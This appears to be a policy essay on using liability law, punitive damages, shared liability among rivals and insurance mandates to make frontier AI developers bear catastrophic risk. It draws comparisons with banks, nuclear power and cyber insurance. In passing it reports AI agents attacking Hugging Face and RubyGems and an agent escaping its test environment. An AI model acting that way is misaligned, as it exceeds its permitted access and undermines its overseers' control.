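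Competition can stop companies from waiting even when they all want to. Suppose two developers could each delay a release by a month, and the resulting reduction in risk would be worth $10 billion to each developer's owners. If both wait, each loses $3 billion of sales and comes out $7 billion ahead. If only one waits, it also loses customers to the other and is $20 billion worse off. Each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so without an agreement neither waits.

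Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. According to thezvi, the filing shows that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but thinks the whole industry should slow down together. That fits the example, because admitting evaluators sets a company back much less than losing a month to a competitor, and a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first.

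Anthropic's written policy moved in the same direction in February 2026, when the company dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. But the change also means that the company is least likely to stop when the race is closest and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

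Anews reports that on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Nobody can yet compare that promise with what the company does as a listed business. Breaking it would bring no automatic penalty, unlike breaking a bank's promise under the pre-commitment proposal.

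The computing contracts add to the pressure. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about $1.4 billion a week, slightly more than Anthropic's weekly sales in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. If a pause slows sales, Anthropic still owes the same amount. It could still withstand some pauses, because it has large reserves and can use chips intended for training to serve paying customers. A pause in training is therefore cheaper than a halt to sales, and a short pause is much cheaper than a long one.

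OpenAI has less of a financial cushion because it spends far more than it earns and needs investors to keep funding it. If they lost interest after it fell behind, a long delay could threaten the company as surely as an accident would.

### Would a government step in?

Creditors of large banks learned in 2008 that governments might rescue them. OpenAI raised the possibility of government support for AI developers in November 2025, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. OpenAI then had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the United States had at least five major developers and others would replace one that failed. Friar said that the word "backstop" had muddied her point,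 and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

Altman had separately described the government as an insurer of last resort for AI. He explained that he meant its role in a catastrophe, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, and was not asking the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. He was probably right about that role, because a government would find it very hard to leave the victims without help. Taxpayers would then bear most of the loss beyond what the developer could pay, much as the deposit insurer did in the bank example.

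Sacks's point about competition is a good reason not to rescue a developer that simply runs out of money, but it does less to settle concerns about the developer's suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google's cloud business and $110 billion with Amazon's, and both companies own shares in it. If Anthropic failed, they would lose a large customer and an investment, and officials might worry about how far the losses would spread. However, the Trump administration has designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, so its investors can hardly count on government support.

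Lenders do not seem to be counting on a rescue either. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt seems to be trading at a yield of around 8.5%. Investors who were sure of a government guarantee would accept a much lower yield. But this is weak evidence about catastrophes, because bond prices mainly reflect the chance that the business will fail for ordinary reasons.

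A rescue of an AI developer might, like the bank rescues, do little for shareholders. Even if owners expected a 50% chance that a government would save the whole value of their shares, the precaution would still be worth $1 billion to them instead of $2 billion. That would seriously weaken their incentive to take it, but the $1 billion reduction is small beside the $14 billion of benefit that they had no financial reason to count even without a rescue.

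## The case for liability as the discipline

A court can make a company take harm to outsiders into account by ordering it to pay for that harm. Supporters of liability argue that a developer expecting such an order will want to know how dangerous its model is before releasing it, just as a bank's shareholders want to know which borrowers will default. If they are right, regulators have less need to check the developer's self-assessment, because the developer must pay for the harm its mistakes cause.

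The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, endorsed this view in September 2026. He told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He urged Congress to refuse the exemption he said the companies were asking for. Dario Amodei, in calling for a slowdown, had made a narrower request for a waiver covering certain safety conversations. Such a waiver would most likely protect rivals from antitrust law when they cooperate, and would not stop a victim from suing. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done with AI.

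Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, so the administration has turned to existing law for a threat. Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, and Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents at once and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

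### Why its supporters prefer liability to rules

Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that rules make companies pay for safety in advance, so legislators must first agree on how large the risk is and which precautions work. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because the company chooses the precautions and pays only if harm occurs. A developer that accepts liability therefore expects to pay little if it is confident in its model, and a lot if it privately has doubts.

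Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage their emissions do. A government can tax emissions because it can measure them, but they think nobody can measure AI risk well enough beforehand to tax it. A court can wait until the harm has happened. They see the strongest case for liability in harm to people who have no contract with the developer, since those people never had a chance to negotiate over the risk.

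### What a claimant has to prove

Three kinds of claim matter most here, and they differ mainly in what the victim must show about the developer's conduct.

| Claim | What the victim must prove | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a harm the law recognises | Proof that the developer took reasonable care |
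| Product liability | The system counts as a product, and a defective design or an inadequate warning caused the harm | Often, proof that no safer design was practical |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity falls in that category and caused the harm | Reasonable care is no defence |

Negligence depends on what a court considers reasonable, which can be stricter than usual industry practice. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the idea into a general test, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm the precaution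 would prevent.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to judge what was reasonable. The White House accord could have the same effect. A company that promised an outside audit and then skipped it would find it harder to persuade a court that it had been careful.

Hand's test counts the whole harm, including the part that the company could never pay. A developer that refused to spend $1 billion on the earlier precaution against a $16 trillion pandemic would be negligent, because the precaution is worth far more to society. As Shavell's analysis predicts, negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive than strict liability. Taking the precaution would cut its expected payment by the whole $0.6 billion under negligence, compared with $0.2 billion under strict liability. Even $0.6 billion is too little to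 justify spending $1 billion just to avoid damages.

That advantage disappears if victims cannot show what the developer did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). Strict liability avoids that problem and also discourages releases that are too dangerous even when the developer takes every sensible precaution.

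The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would make product liability easier to use by classifying AI systems as products. Developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill relies on the threat of lawsuits to make developers build their systems safely, and does not prescribe how they must build them. A victim could win by showing that the developer had a reasonable alternative design. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes other routes, such as showing that the system was unreasonably dangerous when the developer deployed it.

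### When someone else misuses the model

Suppose attackers use an AI model to shut down a town's water supply, and the town sues the model's developer. The town must first show which model the attackers used. The developer may have records of the conversations, but not if the attackers ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

The town must then show that the attack would probably have failed without the model, because civil courts usually require a claimant to prove that its claim is more likely true than not. If a group like this one succeeds 2% of the time without the model and 3% of the time with it, there is a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference in a successful attack, so the town loses. If every case is like this one, the developer pays nothing even though its model caused a third of the successful attacks. If the model had instead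 raised the success rate to 5%, it would have made the difference in 60% of successful attacks, and the developer would have to pay for all of them. Liability would then be too harsh, but it would at least encourage care.

Finally, the town must show that its loss was not too remote from what the developer did. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime, unless the first party should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should answer for misuse in the same way as nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. American courts have not settled the question. Lawyers at a congressional panel said that liability is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an AI agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an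 open model (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

Weil and Arnold expect that people will usually be able to trace harm to a particular AI system. Two incidents in 2026 offer some support. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers of Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers linked a separate attack on RubyGems, a public library of software, to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. But OpenAI had the logs in the first case, and the agents left obvious clues in the second. A criminal who downloads a model and wants to hide will leave less evidence.

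The need to prove foreseeability also affects how honestly a developer assesses itself. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's internal documents. If the developer wrote before release that its model could help attack water systems, the town can use that document to prove the attack was foreseeable. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to find out how dangerous its model is, but also a reason not to write it down. It might avoid some tests, word the results cautiously, or have its lawyers commission the work, hoping to keep it confidential. German banks seem to have priced risks that they did not report, and a developer could do something similar.

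Legislators can reduce this problem by making developers liable for dangers they had reason to know about. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer would then gain little by skipping an obvious test. Laws that require developers to publish their test results also help, because they leave developers less to omit.

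### Charging for the catastrophe in a smaller case

No court can collect more from a company than the company has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge a company for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, when careless conduct causes a smaller accident that the company can pay for. The court would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the much larger harm that the same conduct risked.

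Let P be the chance that releasing a model causes a catastrophe and q the chance of a smaller accident. As before, H is the harm and W the company's payable assets. The company already expects to pay P × W for the catastrophe, so the part it ignores is P × (H − W). To charge for that part only when the smaller accident happens, the court must set punitive damages at

D = P × (H − W) / q.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $16 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and the company could pay at most $200 billion. The company therefore ignores $1.58 billion of expected harm. If there is also a 5% chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million of harm, the punitive damages for that accident should be $31.6 billion. The company can also buy a precaution that halves both risks for $500 million.

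| Expected payments, in $ million | No punitive damages | Full punitive damages | Punitive damages of nine times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the smaller accident | 5 | 1,585 | 50 |
| For the catastrophe | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 1,605 | 70 |
| Saved by the precaution | 12.5 | 802.5 | 35 |

Of the three cases, the company buys the precaution only with full punitive damages, because it then expects to pay exactly what its conduct costs society.

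The last column shows roughly what American courts would allow. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in the example is 316 times the compensation. The Court had upheld a higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), allowing punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that the potential harm it had counted earlier was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the potential victims of a pandemic would be outside a lawsuit about a smaller accident, so the jury could not punish the defendant for the risk to them.

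Many states also allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and some cap them. A legislature could change those rules, but it could not override the constitutional limits. It could instead impose a public fine for dangerous near misses, and courts would judge that fine under the separate ban on excessive fines.

Weil's method also works only if the smaller accident comes first, and fairly often. In the example, the damages stay within the company's $200 billion only if the smaller accident is at least 79 times as likely as the catastrophe. If it is only five times as likely, the damages should be $3.16 trillion. The company would lose everything it has in the smaller case, yet that threat would make it account for only about 6% of the risk it otherwise ignores. If attackers release a virus successfully on their first attempt, there is no earlier case in which to award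 damages.

There were plenty of smaller incidents in 2026, but they did little harm that a court could measure. Hugging Face repelled the attack on it, according to one account at the panel. Even nine times a small loss is a small sum, so under current limits OpenAI would owe very little for an event that alarmed governments. The punishment should also reflect only the catastrophe that the same carelessness made more likely. An agent's escape from its test environment is a warning about losing control of AI systems, but it is weak evidence of whether a chatbot would help someone make a virus.

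A jury would also have to estimate P, for an event that has not happened. Weil and Arnold's objection to taxing AI risk applies here too, although a court would have more evidence by then than a tax office would have beforehand. The developer's estimate might be the most informative one. A company that had recorded an estimate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 could argue for a tenth of the damages, so the proposal would reward low estimates much as bank capital rules do.

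### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. He modelled the idea on American state funds that make other insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

Suppose four developers each have $200 billion of payable assets, and one causes $600 billion of harm. It pays until it has nothing left, and the other three owe the remaining $400 billion, or about $133 billion each if they share it equally. Victims are compensated in full instead of receiving a third of what they are owed. After a $16 trillion pandemic, the four companies together could pay only 5% of the loss, so the scheme helps most with disasters that one company could not pay for but the industry could.

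Friedman's second aim is to make developers watch one another. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance each year of causing the $600 billion disaster. Each of the other three has an expected loss of $1.33 billion a year, and so a reason to press the rival to be careful. They know the technology better than a regulator and can react faster. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools that make models safer, since a safer rival would save them money.

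Each company would also like someone else to do the work. If a monitoring programme costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk, it saves each of the three companies $0.67 billion. No company would pay for the programme by itself, although together they gain $2 billion. They could split the cost, but that requires an agreement between competitors. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Hawley has rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies, and told a Senate hearing that he did not want them "colluding any further". His concern is reasonable, because companies that meet to set safety standards could also choose standards that newcomers cannot afford, or agree to release new models less often and charge more for them.

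Shared liability would also give the companies a common interest in hiding the cause of a disaster. Today a rival that discovered which model the attackers had used might gain customers by saying so, but under Friedman's scheme it could receive a bill for $133 billion.

Friedman would give riskier companies a larger share of the bill and suggests estimating risk from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are hard to fake, but they mostly measure how big a company is, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before. If regulators used the companies' own risk estimates instead, they would face the problem that bank supervisors had with internal models.

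Friedman considers whether sharing the cost would make each company less careful. His main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. That company's incentive to be careful is then the same as without the scheme, so any improvement must come from its rivals' pressure. He also suggests exceptions, for example if the failing company is close to a safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology. A company that expected such an exception would be like a bank that expects a rescue, except that its rivals would pay instead of taxpayers.

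Friedman accepts that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold the first company responsible, the others have little to fear.

### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026 that state legislatures could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* declares the development and release of the most powerful AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts have long treated blasting with explosives. It makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

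- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill counts total deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months, so a series of smaller accidents could cross the threshold. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and control a model capable of harm on this scale.

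The bill addresses several of the difficulties above. A developer could not defend itself by claiming that its model had acted on its own. If one developer built on another's model, victims could collect full damages from either, and the two would divide the cost. A developer that released a model's files would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of it. Passive investors would not be liable, but a parent company that manages the AI work day to day would be, so Alphabet could not easily leave a subsidiary to face the claims alone.

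At least one large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such terms do not bind outsiders who are harmed, but a developer can also use contracts to make customers reimburse it for what it owes those outsiders. The model bill would void any such reimbursement clause for catastrophic harm.

Victims would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to show that its model caused the harm. The town in the earlier example would need to identify the model and show that it had made a difference. The bill leaves the courts to define "caused", but it excludes developers whose contribution was very remote.

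The bill also does not require developers to show that they could pay, or to hold a minimum amount of insurance or reserves, even though its opening findings describe harm too large for victims or the businesses that use the models to absorb or insure against. It would therefore help victims most in disasters that cause between $1 billion and a few hundred billion dollars of harm, where a large developer could pay but victims might struggle to prove carelessness. Below $1 billion, if few people are hurt and no infrastructure fails, victims would rely on existing law. These are the cases in which Weil would make developers pay extra for a catastrophe that could have happened but did not.

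### Proposals to limit liability

The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would have moved the law in the opposite direction. There are serious arguments for limiting liability. A developer cannot control everything that millions of users do, and courts may blame it in hindsight for crimes that nobody could have prevented. Limits can also support a new industry. The United States has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957, and Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap, available only to certified companies, could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily.

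But a cap on liability matters most when the company could pay for the harm in full. A $1 trillion cap would change nothing for a company that could pay only $200 billion. If a cyberattack would do $100 billion of harm, though, a $1 billion cap would cut that company's financial incentive to prevent it by 99%.

Some proposals would protect developers from damages if they met certain conditions, such as publishing their test results and admitting outside evaluators. Weil and Arnold object that these conditions are light by historical standards. Once a company had met them, the threat of damages would give it no reason to take further precautions, including ones that only its own staff knew it needed. Weil and Arnold would instead let a company cite its good practices in court as evidence of reasonable care, which rewards the practices without guaranteeing protection.

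Insurers and company directors have reason to care where these limits fall, because the limits affect which claims an insurance policy has to cover.

### The federal drafts in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these liability proposals by early December. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the AI Agent Accountability Act as a way to hold developers liable for hacking. Both are therefore narrower than a general rule for catastrophic harm, since they might not cover a case about a biological weapon.

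In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Because negligence and product liability are mostly state law, a broad override could take away more claims than the new duty created. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a similar duty and override some state rules, but would let states give more protection (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The bill Anthropic has circulated concentrates on testing and the power to block a release.

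Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for AI liability rules along with mandatory incident reporting. But liability was not among the leading proposals AP listed on 4 December, which were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency. AP found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Until a legislature acts, someone harmed by an AI model has to rely on existing laws, which legal experts told Eastland may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do.

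## The case for insurance as the discipline

A court examines a developer's view of its own risk only after somebody has suffered harm. A liability insurer, which agrees to cover damages a court may order its customer to pay, has to form its own view before it signs the policy. If it underestimates the risk, it loses money. Supporters of insurance hope this would lead insurers to check self-assessments better than bank supervisors checked internal models, since a supervisor who approved a low estimate lost nothing when the loans went bad.

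### How an insurer changes the sums

The hypothetical chemical company described earlier has only $50 million in assets, so it turned down a $2 million safety system that would save it just $250,000 a year in expected damages. Suppose the law requires it to carry $1 billion of insurance, enough to pay in full for the explosion that has a 1% chance of happening each year. An insurer that charges only for the expected loss would set the premium at $10 million a year without the system and $5 million with it, so the company would install the system.

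The company would never buy this much cover by choice, because it would be paying $10 million a year to protect $50 million that it has a 1% chance of losing.

| Expected cost to the company, in $ million a year | Without the system | With the system | Saved by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $1 billion of cover, and the insurer checks for the system | 10 | 5 | 5 |
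| $1 billion of cover, and the insurer cannot tell | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| $200 million of cover, and the insurer checks for the system | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The system costs $2 million, so the company buys it only if it has enough cover and the insurer can verify the purchase. If the insurer cannot, the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. This moral hazard is the main argument against relying on insurers.

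Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, refuse cover to a company that lacks certain safeguards, send inspectors, and refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms. If the law requires cover, an insurer that refuses to sell it can shut the business down. Close monitoring can also reduce risk. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers track their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, and became 30% safer.

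The price of a policy covering AI catastrophe would matter much less than these other tools. The precaution discussed earlier cuts the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $16 billion to society. But it would cut the fair premium by only $2 million on a policy that pays out at most $2 billion. A developer would hardly notice that saving, so an insurer would have more influence by refusing to cover a release until the precaution was in place.

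### What insurance can correct

Trout sets out a general test for when insurance reduces harm, based on the reasons a company takes too little care without insurance, the moral hazard that insurance creates, and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if those efforts more than make up for the moral hazard. For that to happen, the company must be taking too little care without insurance, and the insurer must be in a position to correct this.

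| Why a developer may take too little care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|
| It could not pay the full damages | Charge in advance for harm it would otherwise ignore |
| Rivals benefit from its safety research without paying for it | Pay for the research once and spread the results among its customers |
| One company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation | Hold every customer to a minimum standard |
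| It is racing its rivals | Set a minimum standard, though the race goes on |
| Its founders are optimists and have never seen a catastrophe | Send a bill for the risk every year |
| It expects the government to help after a disaster | Move more of the loss onto private firms |

Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes safety ratings, which no single carmaker had much reason to do.

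Trout is more cautious about races between companies. An insurer that only charged a fair premium would leave each developer with the same choice between safety and speed. An insurer helps only because it doesn't care which customer wins, so it can require safeguards that none of them would adopt alone. But it has no reason to require much more than what protects its own money.

He expects insurance to do little about small, frequent accidents that hurt customers, since customers already punish an unreliable product by leaving. Insurance could do the most about rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Insurers cannot wait for data on such disasters, so they have a reason to study the risk beforehand.

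Trout concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the main problem at the leading developers. He took $20 billion as the most insurers could plausibly cover for one company, and thought in 2025 that Anthropic might not survive a claim of that size. Anthropic now has roughly ten times as much, so $20 billion of cover would change its incentives even less than he supposed. His case rests mainly on the other items in the table, which are harder to measure.

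### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate and argues that a broad one, covering almost every company that builds or uses AI, would achieve very little.

| | The mandate he rejects | The mandate he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and the businesses that use their systems | A few developers of the most capable models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons |
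| How much | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell | Almost any insurer | Only insurers with strong credit ratings |

Under the broad mandate, he expects insurers to compete for a new market by charging too little and to exclude catastrophes wherever the law lets them. The largest developers would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive earns nothing by disagreeing with its parent about risk, so the developer's self-assessment would go unchecked. The narrow mandate would ban this arrangement.

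Developers would struggle to find insurers to sell them the cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. He thinks little would probably be available much beyond $500 million. If a $2 billion policy were available at those rates, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or about a day of Anthropic's sales. Developers could afford that, but the cost alone would not make them slow down.

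His preferred solution is a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that would return unspent premiums to them. All the developers would save money whenever any of them became safer. They also know the technology better than ordinary insurers and could lend the mutual their engineers. If the developers failed to set one up, regulators could force existing insurers to offer the cover jointly.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents. The company did not fund the research, and a firm like his would gain far more customers from the broad mandate he rejects than from the narrow one.

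He and his colleagues have since taken the idea to policymakers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes that the mutual should enforce safety standards, organise reviews by other members after an incident, and pool safety research. The paper argues that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to do this. Most lawsuits end in a settlement that lawyers write, so no expert establishes what went wrong.

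The criticism of the courts is a good one, but a mutual of AI developers would have weaknesses too. Five members cannot spread a $2 billion loss the way a million drivers spread the cost of car crashes. Until the mutual built up reserves, each member would have to pay about $400 million towards such a claim, or the mutual would have to buy cover from other insurers with the same doubts. The members would also choose the board of the body that inspects them. If they all wanted to release new models quickly, the mutual might adopt standards that all of them already met.

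### Price-Anderson and the nuclear industry

American nuclear power offers the closest precedent for this kind of insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to have money available to compensate the public for harm, and in return limits their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the limit encouraged private companies to invest in nuclear power.

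The owners of each site pay annual premiums for $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before January 2024 (American Nuclear Society). If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, so this second layer is worth about $15 billion. The commission puts the total for both layers at more than $16 billion, which is about right if one includes a surcharge of up to 5% that the law also allows.

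| Cost of the accident | Paid by the site's insurer | Paid for each of the 95 reactors | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $158 million | About $34 billion |

Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, in annual instalments. They owe the public nothing beyond the two layers, because the law sets the limit on liability at the maximum insurance available (Congressional Research Service, 2018). In the Act, Congress promised to consider further compensation if damages from an accident exceeded the limit, but did not promise any particular amount.

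The scheme makes money available quickly, but in its second layer the owner whose reactor failed pays the same amount per reactor as an owner whose reactors ran perfectly. In a $5 billion accident, that is $47 million per reactor. The second layer therefore does little to punish carelessness, though it gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. Friedman hopes to create the same pressure from rivals among AI developers.

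This worry was apparently not enough by itself. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but, as Trout points out, the owners set up an effective body to police one another only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects plants, grades them and shares good practices. It mostly relies on peer pressure, but it once helped force out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

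Insurers reinforce the pressure with financial incentives. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells cover only to members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. American Nuclear Insurers, the private insurer for harm to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges riskier ones more.

Trout sees the improvement since 1979 as evidence for mutuals, because American Nuclear Insurers was already insuring the owners when Three Mile Island happened. But the mutual mainly covers damage to the owners' own plants and the cost of having them out of action, losses that owners want to avoid anyway. The nuclear industry therefore offers little evidence that a mutual makes its members more careful about harm to outsiders when their own property is safe.

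Mutual dependence can also encourage secrecy. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor, and embarrassing facts about both began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers whose reputations depended on one another could do the same.

Federal regulators also license every plant and can withdraw the licence, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety comes from insurance and peer inspections. Trout accepts that the threat of regulation helps keep the industry's own system working.

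Five AI developers could copy the nuclear industry's shared layer of insurance, but at $158 million each they would raise less than $0.8 billion. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its reserves, so the small number of companies does not rule out a fund of that size. However, $15 billion would cover less than 0.1% of the losses from a $16 trillion pandemic.

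### The warning from cyber insurance

In a 2025 paper, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, draw the opposite lesson from insurance against hacking. They argue that insurers did little to make their customers more secure and would do no better with AI. Insurers found it hard to compare companies' security, they say, so they based premiums heavily on crude facts such as size and industry. A company that spent more on security might see little change in its premium, like the chemical company whose insurer cannot see the safety system.

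Insurance may even have made it harder to learn from attacks. Earlier work by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often run the investigation after a breach and discourage written reports, because victims could demand them in court. The hacked company may then never receive a clear list of what to fix. Liability similarly tempts an AI developer to avoid creating damaging evidence, but with insurance, the insurer also saves money if such evidence stays hidden.

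Trout accepts that AI developers would be hard to tell apart by risk, but thinks an insurer can still demand particular safeguards when it cannot set an accurate price. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to use a second identity check when staff log in. A crude premium that rises with the size of the business would also discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely. He adds that a government agency would find the risks just as hard to judge, because most of the experts work for the developers.

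He also points to the insurers' financial record. In 2017 two large cyberattacks, NotPetya and WannaCry, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved work online, and then returned to normal after insurers raised their prices.

This record shows that insurers charged enough in total, but Schwarcz and Wolff complain that customers' security did not improve. An insurer can profit steadily from careless customers if it charges all of them for carelessness. Trout acknowledges that the record is little evidence of whether insurers priced each customer's risk correctly, and that they stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes.

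His better reply is that the market under his mandate would differ from the cyber market. Cyber insurers sell modest policies to thousands of companies, so inspecting each one closely usually costs more than it saves. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of five developers could afford a permanent team of engineers. If the law also made developers strictly liable, the insurer would gain less from hiding evidence of carelessness, because victims would not need that evidence to win.

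Even under this mandate, AI insurers would share one problem with cyber insurers, because someone trying to make a weapon with an AI model would change methods when defences improve, as hackers do. Trout says that insurers find it harder to reduce losses when criminals cause them, and that insurance can attract crime, as when kidnappers choose victims whose insurers will pay the ransom. Insurers would probably be better at preventing an AI agent from escaping a test than at anticipating a determined terrorist.

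### What developers could buy in 2026

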